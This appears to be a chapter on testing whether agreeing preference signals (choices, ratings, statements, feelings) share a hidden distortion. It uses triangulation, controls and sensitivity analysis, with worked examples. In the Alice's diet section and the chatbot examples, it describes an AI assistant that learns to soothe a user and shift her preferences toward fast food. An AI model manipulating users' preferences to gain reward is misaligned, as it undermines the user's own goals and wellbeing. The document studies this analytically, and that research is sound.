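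## Testing whether agreement comes from a shared cause

Each of the five causes has its own tests, but an observer who sees four agreeing signals usually suspects several causes at once and can't test them all equally well. A general procedure helps to decide which tests to run and how to read the results together:

1. List the suspected causes, and write down which signals each would affect and in which direction.
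2. Change the most worrying cause for a random half of people, and measure every signal in both halves.
3. Add a signal that the cause can't affect, or that it would push the other way.
4. Include questions to which the observer already knows the right answer.
5. Work out how large the remaining distortions would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Listing the causes

Suppose Dana's employer holds an enrolment meeting where the chief executive gives a glowing presentation about the company. Afterwards, employees favour the stock plan (A) over the fund (B) in their choices, words, ratings and feelings. Before testing anything, the employer could draw up a table like this one.

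| Suspected cause | Choice | Stated preference | Rating | Emotional reaction | Where the cause should have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing presentation | Towards A | Towards A | Towards A | Towards A | Employees who enrol without the meeting |
| No mention of how often companies fail | Towards A | Towards A | Towards A | Towards A | Employees who know the figures |
| Wish to have picked the right employer | Towards A | Towards A | Towards A | Towards A | Judgements of the plan without the company's name |
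| Manager in the room | Towards A | Towards A | Towards A | Little, if private | Unsigned forms |
| Stock plan as the default | Towards A | Little | Little | Little | Employees who must pick a plan themselves |

A default that mainly affects choices would make the signals disagree, so the employer would probably notice it without a special test. Causes that push all four signals towards A need testing first.

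It helps to draw up the table before collecting the signals. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mostly prospective, meaning that researchers deliberately choose approaches that complement one another. Lawlor and colleagues set five minimum criteria for it:

- Researchers compare at least two approaches whose key biases differ and are unrelated.
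- The approaches address the same underlying question.
- The comparison allows for differences in the timing and duration of what each approach studies.
- Researchers name the key biases of each approach.
- They state, where they can, which way each bias would push the result. Ideally, some biases push in opposite directions.

Running several statistical methods on one dataset doesn't meet these criteria, because the same measurement errors and omissions affect every result. The same problem arises when a developer trains three kinds of reward model on the same annotations and finds that they agree.

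Lawlor and colleagues use three estimates of how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease to show why the direction of bias and the duration of exposure matter. Genetic studies gave the largest effect, long-term observational studies a smaller one and drug trials the smallest. They expected bias to exaggerate the observational and trial results and to have little effect on the genetic ones, which would have produced a different order. Duration explained the results better, because the trials covered about five years of lower blood pressure, the observational studies about 13 and the genetic studies a whole lifetime. Preference signals can also cover different periods. Dana's rating on the day she enrols and her regret a year later may differ even if neither is biased.

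### Changing one cause and measuring every signal

The employer now sends a random half of new employees to the meeting and gives the other half a plain factual leaflet. It puts the four signals on a common scale by expressing the average preference for A in standard deviations. (For choices, it can use how employees divide their contributions between the plans.)

| Signal | With the presentation | Without it | Change |
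|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Stated preference | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Rating | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Emotional reaction | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.45 |

The presentation accounts for about 82% (0.45 / 0.55) of the average preference for A. Choices, statements and ratings all fell by the same amount, so comparing them would not have revealed this effect.

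The result is less precise than the table makes it look. If there are n employees in each group and any two signals have a correlation of 0.6, the average of the four signals has a sampling variance of

(1 + 3 × 0.6) / (4n) = 0.7 / n.

With 400 employees in each group, the 95% interval for the remaining preference runs from 0.02 to 0.18, and the presentation's share could be from about 67% to 97%. With 100 in each group, the interval for the remaining preference runs from −0.06 to 0.26, so the employer couldn't tell whether any preference for A remained.

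Although the presentation accounts for 82% of the average, other causes may account for more than 18%. Perhaps the presentation works only on people who don't know how often companies fail. If telling employees the figures, while keeping the presentation, would have lowered the average from 0.55 to 0.15, then missing information accounts for 73% by the same calculation. The two shares add up to more than 100% because removing either cause also prevents the other from having its effect. To test whether the causes interact this way, the employer needs four groups, one for each combination of presentation and disclosure.

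Even if the signals had not changed, the employer would still have to check that the other group had not heard about the presentation.

### Adding a signal the cause cannot affect

An employer can't randomly assign some causes, such as Dana having left a safer job, so it has to look for a signal that those causes don't affect. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence Triangulation in Health Research*, describe this as the central idea of triangulation, which is to find the most important weakness in the existing evidence and then look for evidence that doesn't share it.

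A second signal can be even more useful if the suspected bias would push it in the opposite direction. The European Food Safety Authority's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* gives the example of a study of pesticides and non-Hodgkin lymphoma that compared patients with two control groups, healthy people and people with other cancers. Healthy people might remember past exposure less well than patients, which would exaggerate the link. The same pesticides might have caused the other cancers, which would hide the link. Both comparisons gave similar results, so neither bias was likely to be large.

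Dana's employer could try something similar with employees who are about to leave for a competitor. They may want to believe that the company is a bad investment, so if they also favour its stock, wishful thinking is a poor explanation for everyone's enthusiasm. The comparison is imperfect because people who leave no longer risk losing their job and their savings together, so the stock plan may suit them better than it suits Dana.

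A new signal can be useful even if it resembles the old ones in some ways. Schupbach illustrates this in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* with the history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. He first suspected the pollen's unusual shape, so he tried other pollens. To test whether the cause was some vital force in living matter, he tried inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx. The grains still moved. These experiments shared most of their equipment and conditions, so many errors could have affected them all. Schupbach argues that they were still valuable because each could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not.

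His rule is that a new result supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts that result and a surviving rival predicts its absence. When the result rules out the rival, the hypothesis gains more support the more plausible the rival was and the better it explained the earlier evidence.

For example, suppose that after seeing four signals in favour of A, and before running any experiment, the employer gives a 50% probability to the explanation that employees really value the stock plan, 40% to the presentation and 10% to anything else. It then finds a fifth signal, from a survey that the same employees completed before the meeting, and this also favours A. If that result had a probability of 0.8 under the first explanation, 0.2 under the second and 0.5 under the third, the probability that employees really value the plan becomes

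(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 75%.

If the fifth signal had been collected after the meeting, the presentation would explain it as well as a real preference would. The signal would then have a probability of 0.8 under both explanations, and the probability of a real preference would be only about 52%. If the earlier survey had not favoured A, the probability of a real preference would have dropped to 21%.

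A real preference and an effective presentation can both exist. Schupbach allows for rivals like these, which compete because either alone could explain the evidence. Ruling out the presentation restores the support that the first four signals would have given to a real preference without this rival explanation.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that the rule suits experiments like Brown's but argues that it often fails for agreement between models. If several models of an epidemic predict that a treatment will work, its real-world effectiveness can't by itself explain their predictions. The explanation must also include the models' ability to detect such facts. Harris compares this to a bathroom scale, whose reading depends on a person's weight and on whether the scale works. Developers who test reward learning on simulated annotators need a similar assumption before they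 can treat agreement among the simulations as evidence about people.

### Questions with known answers

People's preferences are hard to check because nobody else knows the right answer, but an observer can mix in some questions with known answers. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) did this in a study where people rated AI responses presented as text or speech. Each session began with a choice between a coherent response and a nonsensical one, and the researchers excluded the 12 of 106 participants who preferred the nonsensical one.

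Even after careless raters are removed, careful raters can still share a bias. The remaining participants rated whichever response came second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. To test for a shared bias, a known-answer question has to be one that the suspected cause could lead people to get wrong.

Epidemiologists use negative controls to test for a shared cause. They repeat a study with an exposure that can't plausibly cause the outcome but is open to the same biases. Lawlor and colleagues explain that if the repeat still finds a link, the size of that link indicates how much bias the original study had.

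Dana's employer could offer two funds with identical holdings and fees, one of them carrying the company's logo. The choice doesn't affect any employee's savings, so a consistent preference for the logo must come from something else. Suppose employees who attended the meeting favour the logo by 0.35 standard deviations. Subtracting that from the original average of 0.55 leaves 0.20 for the stock plan. The experiment left only 0.10, perhaps because the presentation increased preference for the company's stock more than for its logo. The correction is exact only if the cause affects the control question and the real one equally.

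The control is also useful for employees who never saw the presentation. If they still favour the logo by 0.08, much of the 0.10 that remained after the experiment may be general goodwill towards the company. Some employees might say this goodwill is part of what they value, but it's a different reason from thinking the stock is a good place for their savings.

### Bounding what remains

These tests still leave some causes that the employer hasn't changed or excluded. It can ask how strong those causes would have to be to overturn the result, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. In an early example from 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether a hidden trait could explain why smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. They showed that the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

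The answer to the same question is discouraging for the stock plan. Its remaining preference is only 0.10, so another shared distortion of at least that size would eliminate it. The presentation alone produced a distortion of 0.45, more than four times as large.

The original table of causes can supply more specific bounds. Suppose pilot studies suggest that missing information adds between 0 and 0.15 to the preference for A, the wish to have picked the right employer adds between 0 and 0.10, and the manager's presence adds between 0 and 0.05. If the effects simply add up, the real preference lies between

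0.10 − (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.20

and 0.10, before allowing for sampling error. The employer can't say which plan its employees prefer. To conclude that they prefer A, it would have to show that the three effects together come to less than 0.10. Testing disclosure first makes sense, because missing information has the widest range.

If the table didn't show which way these causes pushed, the employer would have to allow for an error of 0.30 on either side, and the range would run from −0.20 to 0.40.

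Epidemiologists have since developed a quantitative version of triangulation that produces a best estimate instead of a range. NIHR Bristol BRC's *Reducing bias in research* explains that an ordinary meta-analysis usually assumes the studies it combines are very similar. The quantitative version first relates each study's question to the question of interest, then estimates the direction and size of each study's bias, and corrects for that bias when combining the results. Researchers have applied it to beta-carotene and heart disease. Observational studies had suggested that beta-carotene protects the heart, while trials found almost no effect. After the correction, the results from the different study designs consistently showed little effect.

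An employer that used this method on preference signals would subtract an estimated bias from each signal and give more weight to signals whose bias it knew more precisely. But the corrections can share an error too. Suppose the employer subtracts 0.45 from all four signals based on one earlier experiment, and that estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Averaging the four corrected signals does not reduce this error. An analyst who treated the corrections as independent would report a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.1.

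### What the pattern of correlations can show

Experiments take time, so researchers often look for signs of shared error in data they already have. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. The employer could, for example, use both ratings and choices to measure attitudes to the stock plan and to flexible working hours.

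| What the two measures have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same attitude, same method (measured twice) | 0.85 |
| Same attitude, different methods | 0.55 |
| Different attitudes, same method | 0.30 |
| Different attitudes, different methods | 0.10 |

Measurements of one attitude by different methods should agree reasonably well, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. They should also agree better with each other than with measurements of a different attitude, which is discriminant validity. Both conditions hold here. The gap between 0.30 and 0.10 suggests that people's answering habits, such as giving generous ratings, raise correlations within one method.

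The matrix is therefore good at finding a bias that belongs to one method and affects several attitudes. A shared distortion can instead affect several methods and only one attitude. If the presentation impressed some employees more than others, it would raise the 0.55 correlation between their ratings and choices of the stock plan, and the employer would count the increase as evidence of validity. A distortion that affected every attitude and method, such as general eagerness to please, would raise the 0.10, but so would any real connection between the two attitudes.

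Researchers have built statistical models to separate traits from methods more exactly. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which proposes an updated version of Campbell and Fiske's approach, these models often fail to reach a solution, do not clearly separate traits from methods, and come in several forms with no agreement on which is best.

Harman's single-factor test is a simpler and very popular check for common method bias, the error that measures share because the same people answered them all in the same way. The researcher runs a factor analysis on all the answers in a survey. If one factor accounts for most of the variance, often defined as more than half, the researcher suspects bias. Otherwise, many researchers conclude the problem isn't serious.

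The test can be wrong in both directions. Suppose that real differences in values give Dana's colleagues' four signals correlations of 0.6, with no distortion at all. The largest factor then accounts for

(1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 70%

of the variance, and the test raises a false alarm. Now suppose employees give four signals about the stock plan and four about flexible hours, and their values on the two subjects are unrelated. Values have a variance of 1 and so does noise, while eagerness to please has a variance of 0.5 and affects all eight signals. Signals about the same subject then have a correlation of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, and signals about different subjects have a correlation of 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. The largest factor accounts for

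(1 + 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2) / 8 = 45%.

The survey passes, although a third of the covariance between signals on the same subject comes from eagerness to please.

A marker question can sometimes correct for this. The researcher adds a question that should be unrelated to the subject, measures its correlation m with the other answers, and adjusts each correlation r to (r − m) / (1 − m). With r at 0.6 and m at 0.2, the result is 0.5, which is what the correlation would have been without the eagerness to please. But the presentation praised only the company, so it would not affect answers to a marker question about flexible hours. The marker correlation would be zero, and the adjustment would leave r at 0.6.

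In 2006, the psychologist Paul Spector called the problem of common method bias exaggerated and something of an urban legend. He argued that if using one method automatically inflated correlations, every pair of variables in a questionnaire would be correlated, and many are not. He recommended that researchers consider which specific biases might affect which measures, instead of suspecting all surveys equally.

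That advice fits the table of causes well, and a low correlation between unrelated questions is some evidence against a distortion that affects every answer. But Spector was writing mainly about correlations between different variables, and a distortion that shifts everyone's answers by the same amount doesn't change those correlations.

### Watching what people do next

AI systems often see only a user's actions. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks whether actions alone could reveal that a user misperceives her experiences. The model user repeatedly picks from several options, each with a fixed success rate she doesn't know. She uses Thompson sampling, which means that before each pick she draws one plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest. The observer sees her picks but not the results.

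Biechy and colleagues first consider a fixed bias that doesn't depend on what she believes. She perceives a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate μ then seems to her to have the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose she notices every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. Options that succeed 50% and 80% of the time then seem to succeed 70% and 88% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded 70% and 88% of the time would have the same experiences, form the same beliefs and make each sequence of picks with the same probability, so no number of observed picks can distinguish the two users. Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 simulated histories of each kind, and the classifiers were right 50% of the time.

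The proof assumes that both users start with the same beliefs and follow the same rule, and that the observer doesn't know how often the options really succeed. In the simulations, an observer who could see the real results learned to tell the users apart. Where results are on record, as share prices are, the simplest remedy is to look at them. In this example the bias also leaves the options in the right order, so the user would still learn which one is best, but she would overestimate both.

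Confirmation bias is more harmful in the model because it depends on the user's beliefs. She notices every success, but the more she expects an option to succeed, the less likely she is to notice when it fails. In one version, the chance that she notices a failure is (1 − m)², where m is the success rate she expects. She notices one failure in four if she expects a 50% success rate, but only one in a hundred if she expects 90%, so she may stay with a poor option forever. In a simulation with four options, her losses from picking worse options over 1,000 rounds were 17 times those of an unbiased user.

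An observer can expose confirmation bias by making an option fail on purpose. After enough failures in a row, an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a strongly biased user keeps picking it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures is enough if the user starts out confident and the bias is strong. In their simulations, the overlap between the two users' next picks fell to 10% after 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the picks, and after 27 rounds when the users picked freely. Unbiased users had about 10 forced failures on average when they picked freely, compared with 16 when the observer dictated their picks.

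These figures come from an extreme case. The biased user initially expected a success rate of 83%, and at that level she would have registered only about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for some weaker biases, but the two users' behaviour becomes harder to distinguish as the bias shrinks.

Forced failures don't expose every fixed bias. If a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, she sees a forced failure just as an unbiased user would. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would expose a fixed bias that makes a user mistake some failures for successes, and whether actions alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

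They also acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, who might lose trust or leave. They would ban fabricated outcomes and allow tests only when people consent, the stakes are low and people can verify the counter-evidence. An employer shouldn't invent a crash in its share price to see how Dana reacts, but it could show her the real histories of companies that failed. Even then, a refusal to switch wouldn't prove confirmation bias. She might be acting out of habit, have good reason to think the company is different, or want to own part of it whatever happens to the price. The model hasn't been tested on people, so it doesn't show how often each of these reasons applies.

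### When signals disagree

Disagreement between two signals shows that at least one contains something the other lacks, but not which one is wrong. Broukhim and colleagues randomly assigned people to read or listen to the same pairs of AI responses to 100 prompts, with about nine people rating each response in each form. Readers and listeners agreed on the better response for only 53 of the prompts, about as many as expected by chance.

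Noise probably explains only part of this disagreement. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. If the difference in ratings between two responses to the same prompt were equally reliable, and readers and listeners valued the same things, they should have agreed on about 78% of prompts. That difference is probably less reliable than the ratings, so the expected agreement would be lower. Still, some of the disagreement seems to come from the medium.

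Neither group consistently favoured one kind of answer that the other rejected. The medium changed preferences in different directions for different prompts, and it had the most effect on prompts that made sense only with the previous turn. The winner changed for 68% of those prompts, compared with 35% of the rest. A good spoken answer may also differ from a good written one, so both groups could be right.

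Both groups still gave higher ratings to longer responses, though the effect was weaker for audio, and both favoured whichever response came second. If length or order misled them, their ratings shared a distortion even though they disagreed on nearly half the winners. Disagreement between signals therefore doesn't rule out a shared distortion.

Changing a suspected cause can help explain a disagreement as well as an agreement. When listeners picked a winner, their ratings of the responses differed by 28 points on average, compared with 42 for readers. Broukhim and colleagues suspected that a flat computer voice made the responses seem more alike, so they tried other voices. The most expressive one closed about 61% of the gap, after adjusting for how widely each person's ratings varied. However, this voice also differed in speed and software, and the result was statistically uncertain.

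Sometimes signals disagree because of how researchers measure them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in AI responses, such as being factual or creative, and then rated 29,347 responses. The researchers first used a simple text feature as a stand-in for each quality, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words for being factual and informative. People who said they valued a quality more did not reward its stand-in detectably more in their ratings. An observer might have concluded from this that people don't know what they want.

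The result changed when Chen and colleagues used other participants' opinions of the model that had written each response. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others thought strong in it. The average effect was 0.93 rating points for each standard deviation of priority and of the model's strength, compared with −0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality. This test of discriminant validity, like Campbell and Fiske's, makes it less likely that the agreement reflected only a general liking for good models.

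Better measurement could explain the result, but so could the fact that averaging many people's opinions removes noise, or that participants had given those opinions only about responses they had chosen. Chen and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap between stated priorities and ratings depends partly on what researchers compare, so a gap alone can't show that people lack insight into themselves.

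Response length may be a shared distortion in the same data. Length was more strongly linked to ratings than any other text feature, at 5.6 points per standard deviation, and people also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Their stated reasons for choosing a response closely matched these perceptions. Ratings, perceptions and reasons could therefore agree because a response was long, although longer responses may also have contained more useful facts.

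A more direct clue is that users who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in their later ratings. A developer who suspects that length is inflating every signal could ask users about length directly, then randomly vary the length of answers while keeping the facts the same.

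## Telling a distortion from a change of mind

An experiment can show that one cause moved all of a person's signals without showing that the cause misled her. Suppose again that 70% of employees with the chatbot favour the stock plan, compared with 58% of those without it. With v for the value and c for the shared distortion, that comparison measures only a sum:

change in v + change in c = 12 points.

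Flattery would have raised c, and a new wish to own part of the company would have raised v. The chatbot may instead have told employees about a discount they had overlooked. In that case v stayed the same and c rose from −12 to zero, so the employees without the chatbot are mistaken.

Moral growth, like a distortion, can change every preference signal at once. Someone who comes to care more about strangers will give more to charity, speak differently about it and feel differently when she sees an appeal. To call any of these changes a distortion, an analyst needs a reference condition, meaning the circumstances in which people's judgements are taken as the standard.

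### Discarding suspect choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) look for the standard in people's own choices. They separate a person's options from "ancillary conditions", such as a default or the time of day, which may affect her choice but which a planner treats as irrelevant to her welfare. One option counts as better than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices between two options conflict, the rule ranks neither above the other.

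For example, in one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. If one student gave both answers, the rule would rank the mug above $2 and below $10 but could not rank it against $5.

Bernheim and Rangel narrow such gaps by discarding suspect choices, in which the person misperceived her options because of a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. A suspect choice is then a mistake if her other choices contradict it. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know traffic comes from the right.

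The best argument for this approach is that an analyst can often detect a misperception without deciding what the person ought to want. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) gives the example of Norma, who picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers that the yellow box holds bananas. It actually holds pears, and the red box holds apples, which she prefers to pears. An analyst can tell that she chose badly by looking inside the boxes, without questioning her taste in fruit.

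But the approach doesn't help with the mugs, because neither group misunderstood what it was being offered. Like the comparison of two brochures, it can also miss a distortion that affects every choice. If every brochure leaves out the same fact, the analyst has to suspect the omission before discarding any choices. When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people with sound judgement, but Dana's colleagues have read the same brochures, so their choices may be distorted in the same way.

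### Is there an undistorted chooser?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that attempts to correct people's preferences assume a rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no psychological evidence that such a chooser exists.

Their best argument concerns Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect self-control, unlimited reasoning power and every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But no fact or calculation may settle how much health should count against enjoyment. If none does, SuperReasoner can follow the display, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning, and removing all of Joe's errors would not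 reveal a hidden preference for either food.

One reply is that this shows only that some choices have no corrected answer. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical energy has probably made a mistake. Correcting Norma's belief about the box requires a fact and her own ranking of fruit, but not an inner rational agent. Sugden has nevertheless continued to argue that most normative behavioural economics relies on such an agent.

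Dana's decision contains both kinds of question. She can be wrong about how often companies fail, because that is a matter of fact. How much security she should give up to own part of her employer may be more like the choice between cake and fruit.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others go further and hold that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Bernheim also thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience into one judgement only when they have to choose or answer a question. This would explain why being given a mug can more than double its apparent value. If Dana first forms a view of the stock plan at the enrolment meeting, the meeting had no earlier v to distort, and her later signals may agree only because they all repeat that view.

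The best reply is that people rarely construct preferences from nothing. The students whose bids followed an arbitrary number still offered more for the better wine. Dana may have no settled opinion about how many points out of ten the stock plan deserves but still have a firm, long-standing wish not to be poor. An analyst can check a newly formed preference against older commitments like that one.

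### Five possible standards

Fuller information is the easiest standard to defend, since hardly anyone wants to choose based on a false belief. But whoever supplies the facts also selects them. If Dana's employer judges her chatbot's influence against "full information" that the chatbot itself provided, the same slant affects both her current signals and the standard. The facts should come from someone with no stake in the answer. Even then, complete information may leave her as undecided as SuperReasoner, and her choice may depend on the layout of the page.

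Reflection gives people a chance to notice conflicts between their judgements. Infante and colleagues discuss a famous case in which the statistician Leonard Savage considered two decisions:

- In one, he could have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He preferred the certain sum.
- In the other, he could have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the chance of the larger prize.

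Together, these answers broke Savage's axioms of rational choice. He then noticed that, by his axioms, each decision was equivalent to choosing between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain sum, so he reversed his second answer and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had just trusted his reaction to a third description more than his reactions to the first two. Someone who trusted the feeling that 10% and 11% are nearly the same could have reversed the first answer instead. The description a person reflects on is also a frame, and it can affect everything she says, chooses and feels afterwards. If Dana wants the stock plan to be good, a week of reflection also gives her more time to build a case for it.

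Consent given beforehand protects people from temptation and from later influence, but it depends on their state when they give it. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. If an employer had collected their consent, ratings and stated preferences at that hour, hunger could have made all three favor unhealthy snacks.

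Asking people which of their choices should count doesn't solve this. Suppose someone chooses fruit when deciding a day ahead, but cake when deciding on the spot. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if she says in advance that her earlier choice should count, that is just another choice made in advance. People can still use advance consent to record wishes that their ordinary choices don't reveal, such as a wish to lose an unconscious prejudice. Gorman and Armstrong include such wishes among the normative assumptions that a system might need in order to infer someone's values.

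A person who endorses a choice afterwards has the advantage of having lived with the result. But whatever changed her choice can also change how she judges it, as when Bob comes to welcome the conspiracy theories that converted him. Sugden (2018), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, argues that the book *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the phrase in his title. When someone's views have changed, the phrase also leaves open whether the earlier or the later self should judge. Regret is usually better evidence than approval in these cases, because a successful influence would tend to suppress regret.

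Freedom from manipulation addresses the worry most directly, but it needs a definition. Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence by comparing how a person changes with how she would have changed without it. That baseline includes every other influence on her, so if the company's posters mislead employees with or without the chatbot, the comparison will miss the posters' effect. The comparison also counts good teaching as influence. Defining manipulation as influence that people object to is no more reliable, because a skilled manipulator can remove the objection.

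An employer could instead look at how the chatbot influenced Dana, by having an auditor read its messages for false statements, hidden sponsorship or pressure aimed at a known weakness. This evidence doesn't depend on Dana's judgement, so whatever distorted her signals can't distort it in the same way. The auditor may still miss a message that is true but selective, especially if he believes the same incomplete story.

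### Alice's diet

Carroll and colleagues use another example to show how hard it is to turn any of these standards into an instruction for an AI system. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. She may have changed her mind on her own. In a second version, the assistant has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages her to eat well. By the end she is truly satisfied, though at the start she would have been horrified by this outcome.

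We can use invented numbers to compare the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues consider. Suppose the assistant works for ten weeks. Each week, it can encourage Alice to eat well, soothe her worries and order fast food, or do nothing.

| | Encourage | Soothe | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful Alice's score for the week | 4 | −10 | 0 |
| Relaxed Alice's score for the week | −4 | 8 | 0 |

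Alice starts out careful. Encouraging her makes her careful the following week, and soothing her makes her relaxed. Left alone, she would stay careful for five weeks and then relax.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice as she is each week | Soothes her throughout, for 62 points against 40 for encouragement |
| Final reward | Alice as she is at the end, judging all ten weeks | Soothes her throughout, for 80 points |
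| Initial reward | Alice as she was at the start | Encourages her throughout, for 40 points |
| Natural shifts reward | Alice as she would have been each week without the assistant | Encourages her for five weeks, then soothes her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Alice as she is each week, but the assistant may not alter how she changes | Lets her relax after five weeks, then soothes her |
| Myopic reward | Alice as she is this week, ignoring later weeks | Encourages her, as long as she starts careful |
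| Privileged reward | Whichever Alice the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer's choice |
| ParetoUD | Both Alices, each of whom must do at least as well as with no assistant | Nothing |

Real-time and final reward both allow the influence Alice feared. Real-time reward at least includes her first week of horror, which final reward leaves out. Under initial reward, the assistant would follow her original request, but it would keep encouraging the diet even if she later learned it was harming her.

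Natural shifts reward is meant to leave room for Alice to develop, but it defeats her purpose, since she asked for help because she expected to weaken. In week six the assistant begins to soothe her because she would have relaxed by then without it, even though its encouragement has kept her careful. The constrained version stops the assistant from pushing her to relax, but also from helping her stay careful. It is also too cautious for a tutor or therapist, since people often go to them to change.

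Myopic reward gives Alice what she asked for only because careful Alice dislikes being soothed. If she enjoyed the reassurance enough to give it a 5, the assistant would soothe her immediately. A myopic assistant also couldn't plan a programme whose benefits come later. Privileged reward works if the developer picks the right Alice, but the objective was supposed to determine which Alice that is. Correcting people's choices for known biases is a form of privileged reward. A system that serves the right preferences can still change them, as happens to Derek, the reluctant poet.

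ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, is the most cautious. Careful Alice would accept a week of soothing only if she got at least two and a half weeks of encouragement for it, while relaxed Alice would accept at most two weeks of encouragement. No mixture satisfies both versions of Alice, so the assistant does nothing. It could order a healthy meal if it found one that both enjoyed.

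We can't tell from the numbers alone which objective is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind an example can change people's judgement of it even when the mathematics stays the same. Suppose Alice's diet was the product of an anxiety disorder, and soothing her worries was good therapy. The scores could be identical, yet many people would now want the assistant to soothe her. Choosing an objective therefore requires a further premise from outside the mathematics, much as inferring values from behaviour requires more than the behaviour itself. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

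### Moral change and noise in repeated judgements

People's judgements also change when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight features of each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. The researchers invited them to five sessions, up to three days apart, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in a shuffled layout that made them harder to recognize. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

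These people changed their answers to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed, though the correlation was only −0.12. The researchers then split people at the median on both measures.

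| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied more and more on a few features |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed their importance considerably |

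Each pattern has at least two explanations. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow the change, or they may have been tired, in which case it should ignore it. People who kept using many features may not have formed a view yet, or they may have been judging each case with care. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, even when researchers collect them repeatedly, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Reasons would help, although people can give sincere reasons for choices they never made.

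Some of the evidence for real change is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are more than random noise, partly because they were more common for difficult pairs. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same pattern for someone whose values never change. If two patients' scores differ by 3, that person will give different answers on two occasions about 9% of the time, compared with 47% if the scores differ by 0.5. Inconsistent answers also make the fitted models unstable. The measure of how much people changed the importance of features adds up changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise.

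The repeated pairs suggest a better test. Suppose someone has a fixed view but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Two of her answers to the same pair will differ with probability

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%,

whether she gives them ten minutes or ten days apart. If her answers differ 18% of the time within a session and 30% of the time between sessions, something other than constant noise has changed. It could still be her mood or tiredness that day and not her values.

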